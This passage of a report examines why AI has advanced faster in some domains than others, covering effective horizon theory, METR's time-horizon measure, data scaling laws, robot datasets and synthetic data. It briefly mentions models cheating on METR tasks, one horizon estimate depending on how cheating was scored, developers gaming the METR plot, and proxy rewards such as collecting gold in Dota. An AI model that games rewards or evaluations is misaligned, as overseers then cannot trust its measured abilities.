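Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan made this precise in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). They imagine a simple learner that works through a game one move at a time. To choose a move, it tries every possible sequence of the next k moves, finishes the game m times with random moves after each sequence, and picks the first move of the sequence with the best average result. If there are A options per move, the effective horizon is

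H = k + log_A(m),

using the smallest value that reliably leads to the best play. Learning a game of T moves then takes about

T² × A^H

moves of practice. The length of the game enters only as a square, while the effective horizon is an exponent. With four options, k = 3 and m = 16, the effective horizon is 5, and a 100-move game takes about 10 million moves to learn. If the effective horizon were 20, it would take about 11 quadrillion.

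Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 game environments in which the same action always has the same effect. It predicted the performance of two standard reinforcement learning methods more accurately than earlier theoretical measures did. It also predicted the benefit of adding intermediate rewards, or of starting from a system that already explores sensibly. The benefit of a sensible starting point may help explain why reinforcement learning has succeeded with language models, which never begin by acting at random. But real work often has unpredictable results and a great many options at each step, so nobody can simply compute the effective horizon of a task like running a company.

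OpenAI Five was an early demonstration that an AI system could learn a task thousands of steps long. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. Each of its players made a decision roughly every eighth of a second, or about 20,000 per game, while a game of Go takes a few hundred moves. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games.

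OpenAI rewarded its system for the final result and also gave it small rewards for things that usually lead to a win, such as killing opponents and collecting gold. Training also gave less weight to more distant rewards. In the version OpenAI described in 2018, a reward's weight was multiplied by 0.9997 for each decision that came before it, so a reward five minutes away, or about 2,300 decisions, counted half as much as an immediate one. When OpenAI trained a one-against-one version on wins and losses alone, learning was about ten times slower.

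Each practice game also cost very little, because Dota runs on a computer. OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, in a restricted version with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. So a long horizon doesn't rule out learning by trial and error when a simulator is available, but OpenAI Five needed far more practice than is possible in domains where attempts are slow or expensive.

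### Breaking long tasks into shorter ones

The rewards for kills and gold in Dota are proxies for winning, so a system could learn to collect gold instead. A safer option is to reward correct steps, if developers can tell which ones are correct. *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that operates phone apps. It compared the agent's actions with recorded expert demonstrations to find the first wrong step. It then rewarded the steps before that one and penalized the wrong step, so the agent still got credit for the correct steps in an attempt that failed near the end.

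The agent learned from about 15,000 demonstrations and completed 33.7% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a test with working Android apps. A system of similar size that had used 145,000 demonstrations completed 33.3%. Other small systems did much better, and one that had collected new experience by using apps completed 66.4%. The method's main advantage is therefore that it needs less data. However, it requires an expert's answer for every step, which is practical for booking a table but not for tasks that no expert has done.

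Developers can also split a task into subgoals, with a planner choosing the next one and another system carrying it out. But splitting the task only when the system is in use may not make up for training it on distant goals. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained simulated robots on recorded behaviour, with goals that lay nearer or further ahead in the recording. During testing, a perfect planner gave each robot only nearby subgoals. Even so, robots that had learned by imitation with distant goals did much worse than those trained with nearer ones.

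Long tasks are harder to learn because many routes lead to the same distant goal. If a robot has to move three objects, it can reach the same final arrangement in six different orders, so knowing that arrangement barely helps it choose which object to pick up next. A system trained on distant goals therefore learns to pay little attention to them. Robots that learned by reinforcement had less of this problem, and results improved when a system trained on nearby goals served as a teacher for one trained on distant goals.

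Motwani and colleagues used a curriculum, which means training on easier tasks before harder ones, to teach a model longer tasks. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on single maths questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. A program checked only the final answer. The table compares this with other ways of using the same amount of computing.

| Questions in the chain | Before training | Trained on single questions | Trained only on chains of five | Trained on chains of one to five, in order |
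|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

Getting better at single questions hardly helped the model with chains, and training only on the longest chains made it worse at them. The longest chains gave it too few successes to learn from. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 earns a reward. But if the model has already mastered the first nine steps, about half its attempts succeed, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the tenth. Motwani and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at full length, but much more slowly with a curriculum of gradually longer chains.

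Some of the improvement carried over to tasks that nobody had chained. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on the same questions, and its score on logic puzzles doubled. Its geometry score fell slightly. The model was small and started from a low base, and it still failed nine in ten chains of five school questions. The method also needs short tasks that a program can check and link. Maths questions are easy to link, but it is much less clear what short, checkable tasks would add up to writing a good novel.

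### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

1. It pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable time, it relies on an estimate.
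2. It has a model attempt each task six times and scores the attempts automatically. Reviewers look for cheating.
3. It fits a curve for the chance of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t).

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is t = 2^(α/β). A higher β means that success declines faster as tasks get longer. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that β averaged about 0.6 in METR's original data. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

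In January 2026 METR published estimates based on a larger set of 228 tasks. The figures below predate a correction it made that March.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

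The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days among models released since 2024. The best models have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol a month later depended mostly on how METR scored cheating.

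The longest tasks also have the weakest human data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* objects that the timings include only people who persisted and succeeded. One of the measure's creators at METR agrees that counting failed attempts would make the tasks look longer, but notes an opposite bias, since top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. He also says that errors in the human timings affect the trend much less than they affect any single model's result, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours.

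A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six tasks in the original set took between two and four hours, and most of them came from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore have raised its model's horizon by training it for such contests. METR has since added tasks, but the confidence intervals in the table are still wide.

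METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian question this. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better by all 12 measures they tried, with the biggest improvements for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also calculated an ability score that doesn't convert difficulty into minutes, and after rescaling, it followed almost the same path as METR's estimates. This suggests that METR's trend reflects a real increase in ability, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

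Holding the success rate at 50% also makes it harder to compare models with people, who fail more often as tasks get longer. A model could match people on week-long tasks while succeeding much less than half the time. For this reason, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's trend probably understates how fast AI is approaching human performance. But a 50% success rate is often far too low for practical use, and the horizon at 99% reliability is almost unknown. Ord notes that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well give answers that differ by a factor of 20.

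Finally, human working time is not the same as the number of steps. A person would need hours to look up and add 2,176 numbers, while a spreadsheet does it instantly. A model may be completely unable to solve a spatial puzzle that a person solves at a glance. METR tries to limit the problem by choosing tasks that people couldn't easily divide up and do in parallel, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks. It also excludes a benchmark from its main comparison of domains if, for most models, doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by less than about 28%. In such a domain, a model's time horizon would be of very little use in predicting which tasks it can do.

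## How much data does a domain need, and where can it come from?

Most AI systems learn from examples first, even if they later train by attempting tasks and being scored on the results. How many examples they need depends on how quickly their errors fall as data is added, which varies greatly between domains.

### How error falls as data grow

In many domains the error follows a power law,

error = a × m^(−b),

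where m is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and the exponent b sets how steeply the error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. That is about 10 times as much if b is 0.3, and about 1,000 times as much if b is 0.1.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the first such measurements across several domains. They split each dataset into random subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size for each subset. They tested every model on the same held-out data. The last column below follows from their exponents.

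| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | About 225 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text | 0.094 | About 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word of a text | 0.066 | Over 30,000 times |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each task has its own measure of error. Even for the same image classifiers, the exponent was 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when any of five guesses could be right. Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* notes that earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. Real systems therefore learn more slowly than theorists expected.

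Better network designs lowered the error but did not make the curve steeper. Two very different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. A better design therefore has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor, and that factor is larger where extra data helps less. Cutting the error by 10% is equivalent to having 1.4 times as much data if the exponent b is 0.3, but 2.9 times as much if b is 0.1.

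The power law fails at both ends of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the classifiers did no better than guessing. At the other end there is usually a floor that no amount of data can remove, so later researchers often fit

error = floor + a × m^(−b).

Including a floor can change the exponent a great deal. Chinchilla, the best-known fit for language models, includes one. Educating Silicon's 2023 essay *On the ordering of miracles* calculates from this fit that halving the reducible part of the error takes 11.9 times as much text and a model 7.6 times as large. That implies an exponent of about 0.28, whereas Hestness and colleagues found 0.066 for words without subtracting a floor. Much of the difference probably comes from the floor, since even a perfect model can't predict exactly which word a writer will choose next.

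*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fitted curves with a floor to nine methods on eight tabular datasets of the kind businesses keep. The exponent was 0.184 for a weather dataset and 0.0055 for a delivery-time dataset, so ten times as much data would remove about 35% of the reducible error for weather but only about 1% for deliveries. On seven of the eight datasets, one shared exponent fitted all the methods almost as well as separate ones. This supports the finding by Hestness and colleagues that the exponent depends mainly on the domain.

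Nobody can reliably predict the exponent for a new domain. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives it from how redundant the data are, with more redundancy giving a smaller exponent. Developers still have to measure the curve on small samples and extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a scaling law is a local fit rather than a universal theorem, so the extrapolation can be wrong.

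A domain also needs more data when its users can tolerate fewer errors. Educating Silicon contrasts protein design, where a 90% failure rate is acceptable because a laboratory can test ten candidates, with driving, where a system that crashes on every second trip is useless. If b is 0.3, cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 takes nearly 5 million times as much data. The essay used this reasoning to explain why AI could make art before it could drive, but it also predicted that new methods would solve the hard problems sooner than the curves implied. Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, which suggests the prediction was right.

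### What a count of examples leaves out

A large dataset can still contain almost nothing about a particular situation. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the robot maker AgiBot, measured this with a robot trained on 30,000 hours of recordings. AgiBot tested the robot on 100 tasks in 20 groups, using rooms and objects that were not in the training data, and counted the hours of training data that covered each group.

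| Skill | Hours of training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping | 824 | 76.7% |
| Passing an object from hand to hand | 591 | 70.0% |
| Sweeping | 65 | 3.3% |
| Using a zip | 16 | 0% |

Wiping and sweeping are similar movements, but the robot had seen about 13 times as much wiping. The correlation between hours of data (on a logarithmic scale) and success was 0.80, excluding one very easy group. In the fitted curve, ten times as many hours multiplied the odds of success by about 7, which would raise a skill's success rate from 10% to 44%. Some of the correlation may arise because people record fewer examples of difficult skills, and AgiBot acknowledges that difficulty may play a part.

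Varied data helps more than additional recordings of the same situation. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which robots handled new settings better as the number of environments and objects grew, while additional demonstrations soon stopped helping. In driving, rare cases matter most. If a hazard appears once in a million miles, a fleet that has driven 100,000 miles has probably never encountered it.

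Labels also vary in quality. Hestness and colleagues list mislabelled examples among the likely causes of an error floor. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but consistent ones, such as the racial bias in health spending, do not.

A dataset may also show a finished product without showing how anyone made it. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they gripped it. To test how much such details matter, Zheng and colleagues trained robots on the same videos of people using their hands but varied how the movement was described. Robots that learned only from the path of the wrist did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing their hands too early. Robots that learned from the angles of all the finger joints did best overall.

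Incomplete recordings can still train part of a system. AgiBot's robot has one component that predicts what the scene should look like next, and another that computes which movements would produce that change. The first can learn from videos with no record of motor commands. The second can learn from failed attempts, because even a missed grasp shows what a command does to the arm.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

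AlphaFold learned from an archive that biologists had built for other reasons. Since 1971 they have deposited the protein structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank, so that others can check and use them. This gave AlphaFold roughly 100,000 structures to learn from. If each took six months of work, that is 50,000 years of labour, which no AI company could have paid for just to train a model.

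AlphaFold benefited almost as much from a second archive, the billions of protein sequences that biologists have recorded without determining their structures. It compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues to the shape. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

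The CASP contests, which began in 1994, also gave the field an independent test. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's typical backbone error was less than the width of a carbon atom.

That result left parts of protein structure unsolved. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues reported confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape, at least when the protein is on its own. AlphaFold also predicts a single structure, whereas many proteins change shape as they work. The archive has the same limitation, since most of its entries describe proteins held still in crystals. Later versions of AlphaFold can predict how proteins bind to one another and to drug-like molecules, but a correct structure still isn't enough to predict whether a drug will help a patient.

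### AlphaGo Zero and data made by rules

AlphaGo Zero needed no archive because it could produce its own games. It repeated the following steps.

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and which side will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network would choose by itself.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
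4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search chose and to the actual winner.

The improved network then makes the next search stronger, so the data improves as play improves, unlike a fixed collection of human games.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The original AlphaGo had started from about 160,000 human games, so self-play produced roughly 30 times as many.

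Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. If both sides are equally good, each wins about half the time, which is when a result carries the most information. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little from the results.

Few domains have rules this complete, and complete rules aren't always enough to generate the data. The laws of physics determine how a protein folds, but simulating the process atom by atom is too slow to replace the Protein Data Bank.

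### Robotics and data that people have to collect

Robots that handle objects have neither a large archive nor an exact simulator to learn from. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but training a robot requires camera images paired with motor commands, and precise movements are very hard to recover from ordinary video.

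The traditional way to get such data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records images and movements. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* explains that teleoperation is expensive, because every recording needs a robot and an operator, and clumsy, because operators often can't feel what the robot touches. People work much faster with their own hands. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a project that collected 1,400 human demonstrations an hour, compared with 135 by robot.

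Many companies therefore record people instead. One start-up offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras mounted on the cleaners' caps, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. The table lists some of the largest datasets that companies and researchers have described, with their hours converted into years of continuous recording. The figures come from Understanding AI; Generalist AI's *GEN-1*; Paxton (2026), *Ep#102*; O’Shei (2026), *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*; and City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*.

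| Dataset | What it records | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, the largest open robot dataset | Robots doing tasks | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Lightwheel, open | First-person video of people | 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist AI, private | Real-world physical tasks | 500,000 | 57 |
| NVIDIA, one-tenth open | People, with head and hand tracking | 1 million | 114 |
| Maniformer, private | People wearing recording devices | Over 1 million | Over 114 |

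The private totals are the companies' own claims. Goldberg's 100,000 years is nearly 900 times as long as even a million hours. But his figure is based on how much data language models were trained on, and robots may need far more or far less. Scaling experiments are better evidence of how much they need.

AgiBot trained its robot with 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, and success rates across the 100 tasks were 17.1%, 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. The failure rate fell from 82.9% to 55.9% with a hundred times as much data. If failures followed a power law, the exponent would be less than 0.1, and halving the failure rate would take thousands of times as much data. But the improvement was faster at the end, so four points are a weak basis for extrapolation. The larger runs could also use more computing power, and all four runs started from components already trained on over 30,000 hours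 of recordings.

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained on up to 20,854 hours of video of people. They then gave each model a small number of robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000. The error in predicting human hand movements fitted

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

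almost perfectly, where D is the amount of video. (D must be in thousands of hours. If it were in hours, as the paper defines it, the error would be negative for the larger datasets.) They see no diminishing returns, but under this formula each doubling helps by the same amount, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The formula would also reach zero error at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

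More data may help less than a better design. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), 10,000 hours of human video raised a robot model's success in a simulated test from 69.5% to 80.0%. A different version of the model reached 87.9% without any human video. But the test conditions resembled the training conditions, and the video helped both versions when conditions changed.

Generalist AI declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data" in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, when it had 270,000 hours of data. That seems premature, since the company says its successor, trained on 500,000 hours, still doesn't solve all tasks. But its results show that data can stop being the bottleneck for a particular model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Generalist AI's models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while those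 with at least seven billion kept improving. The survey also cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally followed power laws, but the survey finds no universal exponents and no reliable link between prediction error and success on real tasks.

Robots at work can also collect data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years as its robots sorted more than 100 million packages. But a robot has to be useful before anyone will put it to work, and most robots in use repeat the same few movements.

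### Learning from other domains

A developer can reduce the data a new task needs by starting with a model that has already learned from broad data, an approach called transfer. Such a model doesn't have to learn from scratch what a cup looks like or how objects fall, so the new examples only have to cover what is different about the task. *Physical AI* cites a robot study in which a broadly trained model matched single-task models with 3 to 5 times less data for the task. The advantage was larger when test conditions differed from training.

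Zheng and colleagues took this much further. They trained a model on their 20,000 hours of human video, then on 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes. After one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of folding a shirt, the model succeeded 88% of the time. With the same numbers of demonstrations for each bottle, it unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time. Models that skipped either of the first two training stages failed. The new tasks shared movements with the earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would learn something unfamiliar.

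Human data can also make a robot perform worse. In *UniWAM* (2026), robots improved steadily as their training data grew from 250 to 5,000 hours of robot recordings, but adding an equal amount of human video lowered performance when the datasets were small. *HubEgo-100K* cites one study in which too high a ratio of human to robot data also lowered performance, and another in which human examples helped a robot model only after it had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. One explanation is that a model with little training treats a human hand and a robot gripper as unrelated, and learns what they have in common only through broader training.

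Transfer has gone furthest in language models, which can draw on the largest stock of data. Rozanov and colleagues cite a model that reached the best results of its time on competition mathematics after training 15 times over on just 817 carefully chosen examples. So few were enough because the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. A language model has much less to start from in a field with little written material.

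### How far synthetic data can replace real data

Synthetic data come from a program instead of recordings of the world. They can replace real data completely when the program follows the true rules, as in Go. They can almost do so for walking robots. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, had a simulated robot attempt to walk millions of times, and the real robot could then walk too. The company said the simulation produced years of experience in a few hours.

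Handling objects is much harder to simulate. Whether a glass stays in a gripper depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact points of contact, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop it. A robot trained in a slightly inaccurate simulator may work there but fail in reality.

Developers can partly get around this by randomly varying the simulator's settings. If a robot has practised with many levels of friction, the real level may be just one more variation. OpenAI trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube this way, using the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience. More recently, the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated demonstrations in 94,200 environments, and a real robot trained on them could do tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers limited the work to rigid and hinged objects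 because simulators are accurate enough for those. They left handling cloth, rope and food, and fitting a peg into a hole, as open problems.

A few human demonstrations can make simulated practice far more efficient. In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. It failed when they rewarded only complete success, because random movements almost never drive in a nail. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and had better technique.

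A model can also generate training data for itself or for another model, but it may then repeat its own mistakes. An independent check reduces this risk. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal maths problems. A language model produced most of them by translating ordinary problems into a formal language. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because a proof checker can verify any solution to the problem as translated.

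Without such a checker, developers can still train a model on the outputs it is most confident in. Jumper and colleagues had an early version of AlphaFold predict about 350,000 protein structures that nobody had measured. They then trained a new, considerably more accurate version on the confident predictions and real structures. This worked because the confidence estimates were good and the first version had already learned from the Protein Data Bank.

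## Do these factors explain which domains have advanced fastest?

Checkable goals, short chains of steps and plentiful data explain the broad order in which domains have advanced. AI has progressed furthest in board games, contest maths and coding, where a program can check the answer, and much less in handling objects, where data are scarce. These factors explain the speed of progress less well. Few domains have comparable measurements, and a domain with one of these advantages usually has the others, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

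### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In July 2025 METR estimated 50% time horizons in several domains. It chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find published scores for many leading models. It used the same kind of curve as for its software tasks, in which β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For benchmarks with separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR estimated both β and the horizon. For those with only an overall percentage, it set β at 0.6, the average for its own software tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that percentage.

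Suppose every task takes ten minutes and a model completes 80% of them. With β at 0.6, its horizon is about 50 minutes. If β were really 1.2 in that domain, the horizon would be 22 minutes.

For driving, METR used drivers' reports of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving system went before a disengagement, when the human takes back control. It converted miles into minutes and counted an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. A system that fails at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, has a 50% horizon of k × ln 2, or about 0.69k.

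| Domain | 50% time horizon, early to mid-2025 | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths (mock AIME) | 50 to over 200 minutes | About 3 months | 16-fold |
| Software, coding contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | 4- to 64-fold |
| Using a computer's screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Estimated from driver reports | About 20 months | 1.5-fold |

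METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Maths and coding did well, as expected from these factors. Computer use was about two years behind, partly because models clicked inaccurately, a problem that has little to do with checking, horizon or the amount of data. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in over 75% of them, often after the model had made a correct plan. Poor clicking can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also lagged on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

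These factors don't explain driving well. A car gets quick feedback on most of what it does, and a large fleet can record a lot of driving. METR applied the same 50% standard to driving as to maths, so the greater reliability that road safety demands can't explain the slower doubling. Most of the remaining failures may come from rare situations that even a large dataset hardly covers. The figure is also for Tesla and may not represent driving in general. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo didn't publish the data needed to calculate a horizon.

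Some of the estimates of how long tasks take humans are rough. One of METR's researchers timed himself on 28 maths questions, and based the times for coding problems on his own practice for job interviews. The driving data may also overstate Tesla's performance, because people may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. When METR tried its approximate method on its own software tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two.

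The choice of domains is a bigger problem. Researchers favour tasks that are easy to check, and they may also build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly feature in these benchmarks. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the domains where the factors predict slow progress.

### Changes since mid-2025

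When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of software tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. If new tasks can change the trend in software, the best-measured domain, small differences between domains mean little. The nearly sevenfold gap between maths and driving would probably remain after such a revision, but a twofold gap between maths and coding might not.

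The best models have since progressed to software tasks that take people 16 hours, the length at which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Contest maths is also becoming too easy to measure further progress, now that models have reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Open problems are harder, but nobody knows in advance how long a person would take to solve them.

Waymo's own analysis now shows that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Crashes and disengagements measure different things, so this result doesn't give a new doubling time, but it does make Tesla's slow trend look less like a limit on automated driving in general.

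### Office work, judged by people who do it

Most office work has no answer key, so in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge how well language models do it.

1. They took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
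2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task and included all the information needed to do it.
3. A pool of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in no more than 700 words.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers from 1 to 9. Nobody told them that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

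The study covers 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, reducing the fitted success rate from 63% on one-hour tasks to 57% on ten-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues applied the same analysis to METR's data and found a drop of 1.08 in the log-odds. The table shows what these two slopes imply for a model that completes half of all tasks of length h.

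| Task length | Office tasks (slope 0.27) | METR's tasks (slope 1.08) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of h | 57% | 75% |
| h | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times h | 43% | 25% |
| A hundred times h | 37% | 10% |

Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%. Mertens and colleagues call this broad improvement a "rising tide", in contrast to a "crashing wave", in which tasks of a certain length suddenly become feasible. If the trend continued, models would succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, although Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

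This is stronger evidence against using human working time to measure difficulty than against the horizon explanation itself, because a task can take a person a long time without having many dependent steps. METR similarly found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and still answered 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, probably because a question about a long film needs few extra steps. In Mertens and colleagues' mathematical version of this idea, the slope is steep only if longer tasks in a domain contain many more dependent steps. The slope was 0.34 in architecture and engineering and 0.29 in computing and mathematics, but indistinguishable from zero in legal work and among healthcare practitioners.

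The study's design also removed much of what makes long tasks hard. Each example had to fit into about 150 words, and the models didn't have to find information, edit files or deal with other people over several days. A task that might take a person 20 hours is a poor test of sustained work if a model can answer it in 700 words. The raters also judged only the text, not what would have happened if someone had acted on it. Errors in the reported task lengths could also flatten the slope, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference from METR's figure.

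Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across job families, with only a few exceptions. This is harder to square with the verifier's law, the claim that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to check. Computing has far more automatic checks than community and social service, so a simple reading of the law would predict faster gains in computing. Transfer between domains may explain the similar gains, since all the tasks were in text and were done by the same general-purpose models. A model that gets better at reasoning by practising maths may also get better at planning a social worker's caseload.

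### A forecast from 2017

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) lists eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. Several are similar to the factors in this report, so the list provides an early test of how well such factors predict progress.

| Criterion for a suitable task | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs | Overtaken. Language models handle open-ended requests. |
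| Large digital datasets of inputs and outputs exist or can be created | Still important, but a broadly trained model needs far fewer examples of each new task. |
| It has clear feedback, goals and metrics | Still a large advantage, though learned judges now allow some training without exact metrics. |
| It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense | Overtaken. Models do software tasks that take skilled people hours. |
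| Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | Partly overtaken. Models can explain their answers, but the explanation may not match how they reached them. |
| It tolerates some errors | Still holds. |
| The thing to be learned doesn't change quickly | Weaker. A model can use new information in its prompt without retraining. |
| It needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility | Mostly holds. AgiBot's robot still failed more than half the time. |

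The criteria about the physical world and tolerance for error have stayed the most accurate, while the one about long reasoning has become the least accurate. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made an exception to the reasoning criterion for chess and Go, because a computer can simulate those games perfectly and produce millions of labelled examples. They thought most real domains lacked such a simulation, and they didn't foresee that a model could first learn broadly from text and then practise reasoning on questions with known answers.

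They also named tasks that were much less suitable: interviewing witnesses, developing a winning legal strategy, discussing cases with other doctors, and comforting patients. Language models now do written versions of this kind of work. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers accepted 49.8% of answers to legal tasks and 64.9% of answers to healthcare practitioners' tasks without edits. Legal work had the lowest rate of all 22 job families, as the 2017 criteria might suggest. But these averages include many easier tasks, and no model had to question a witness or comfort a patient in person.

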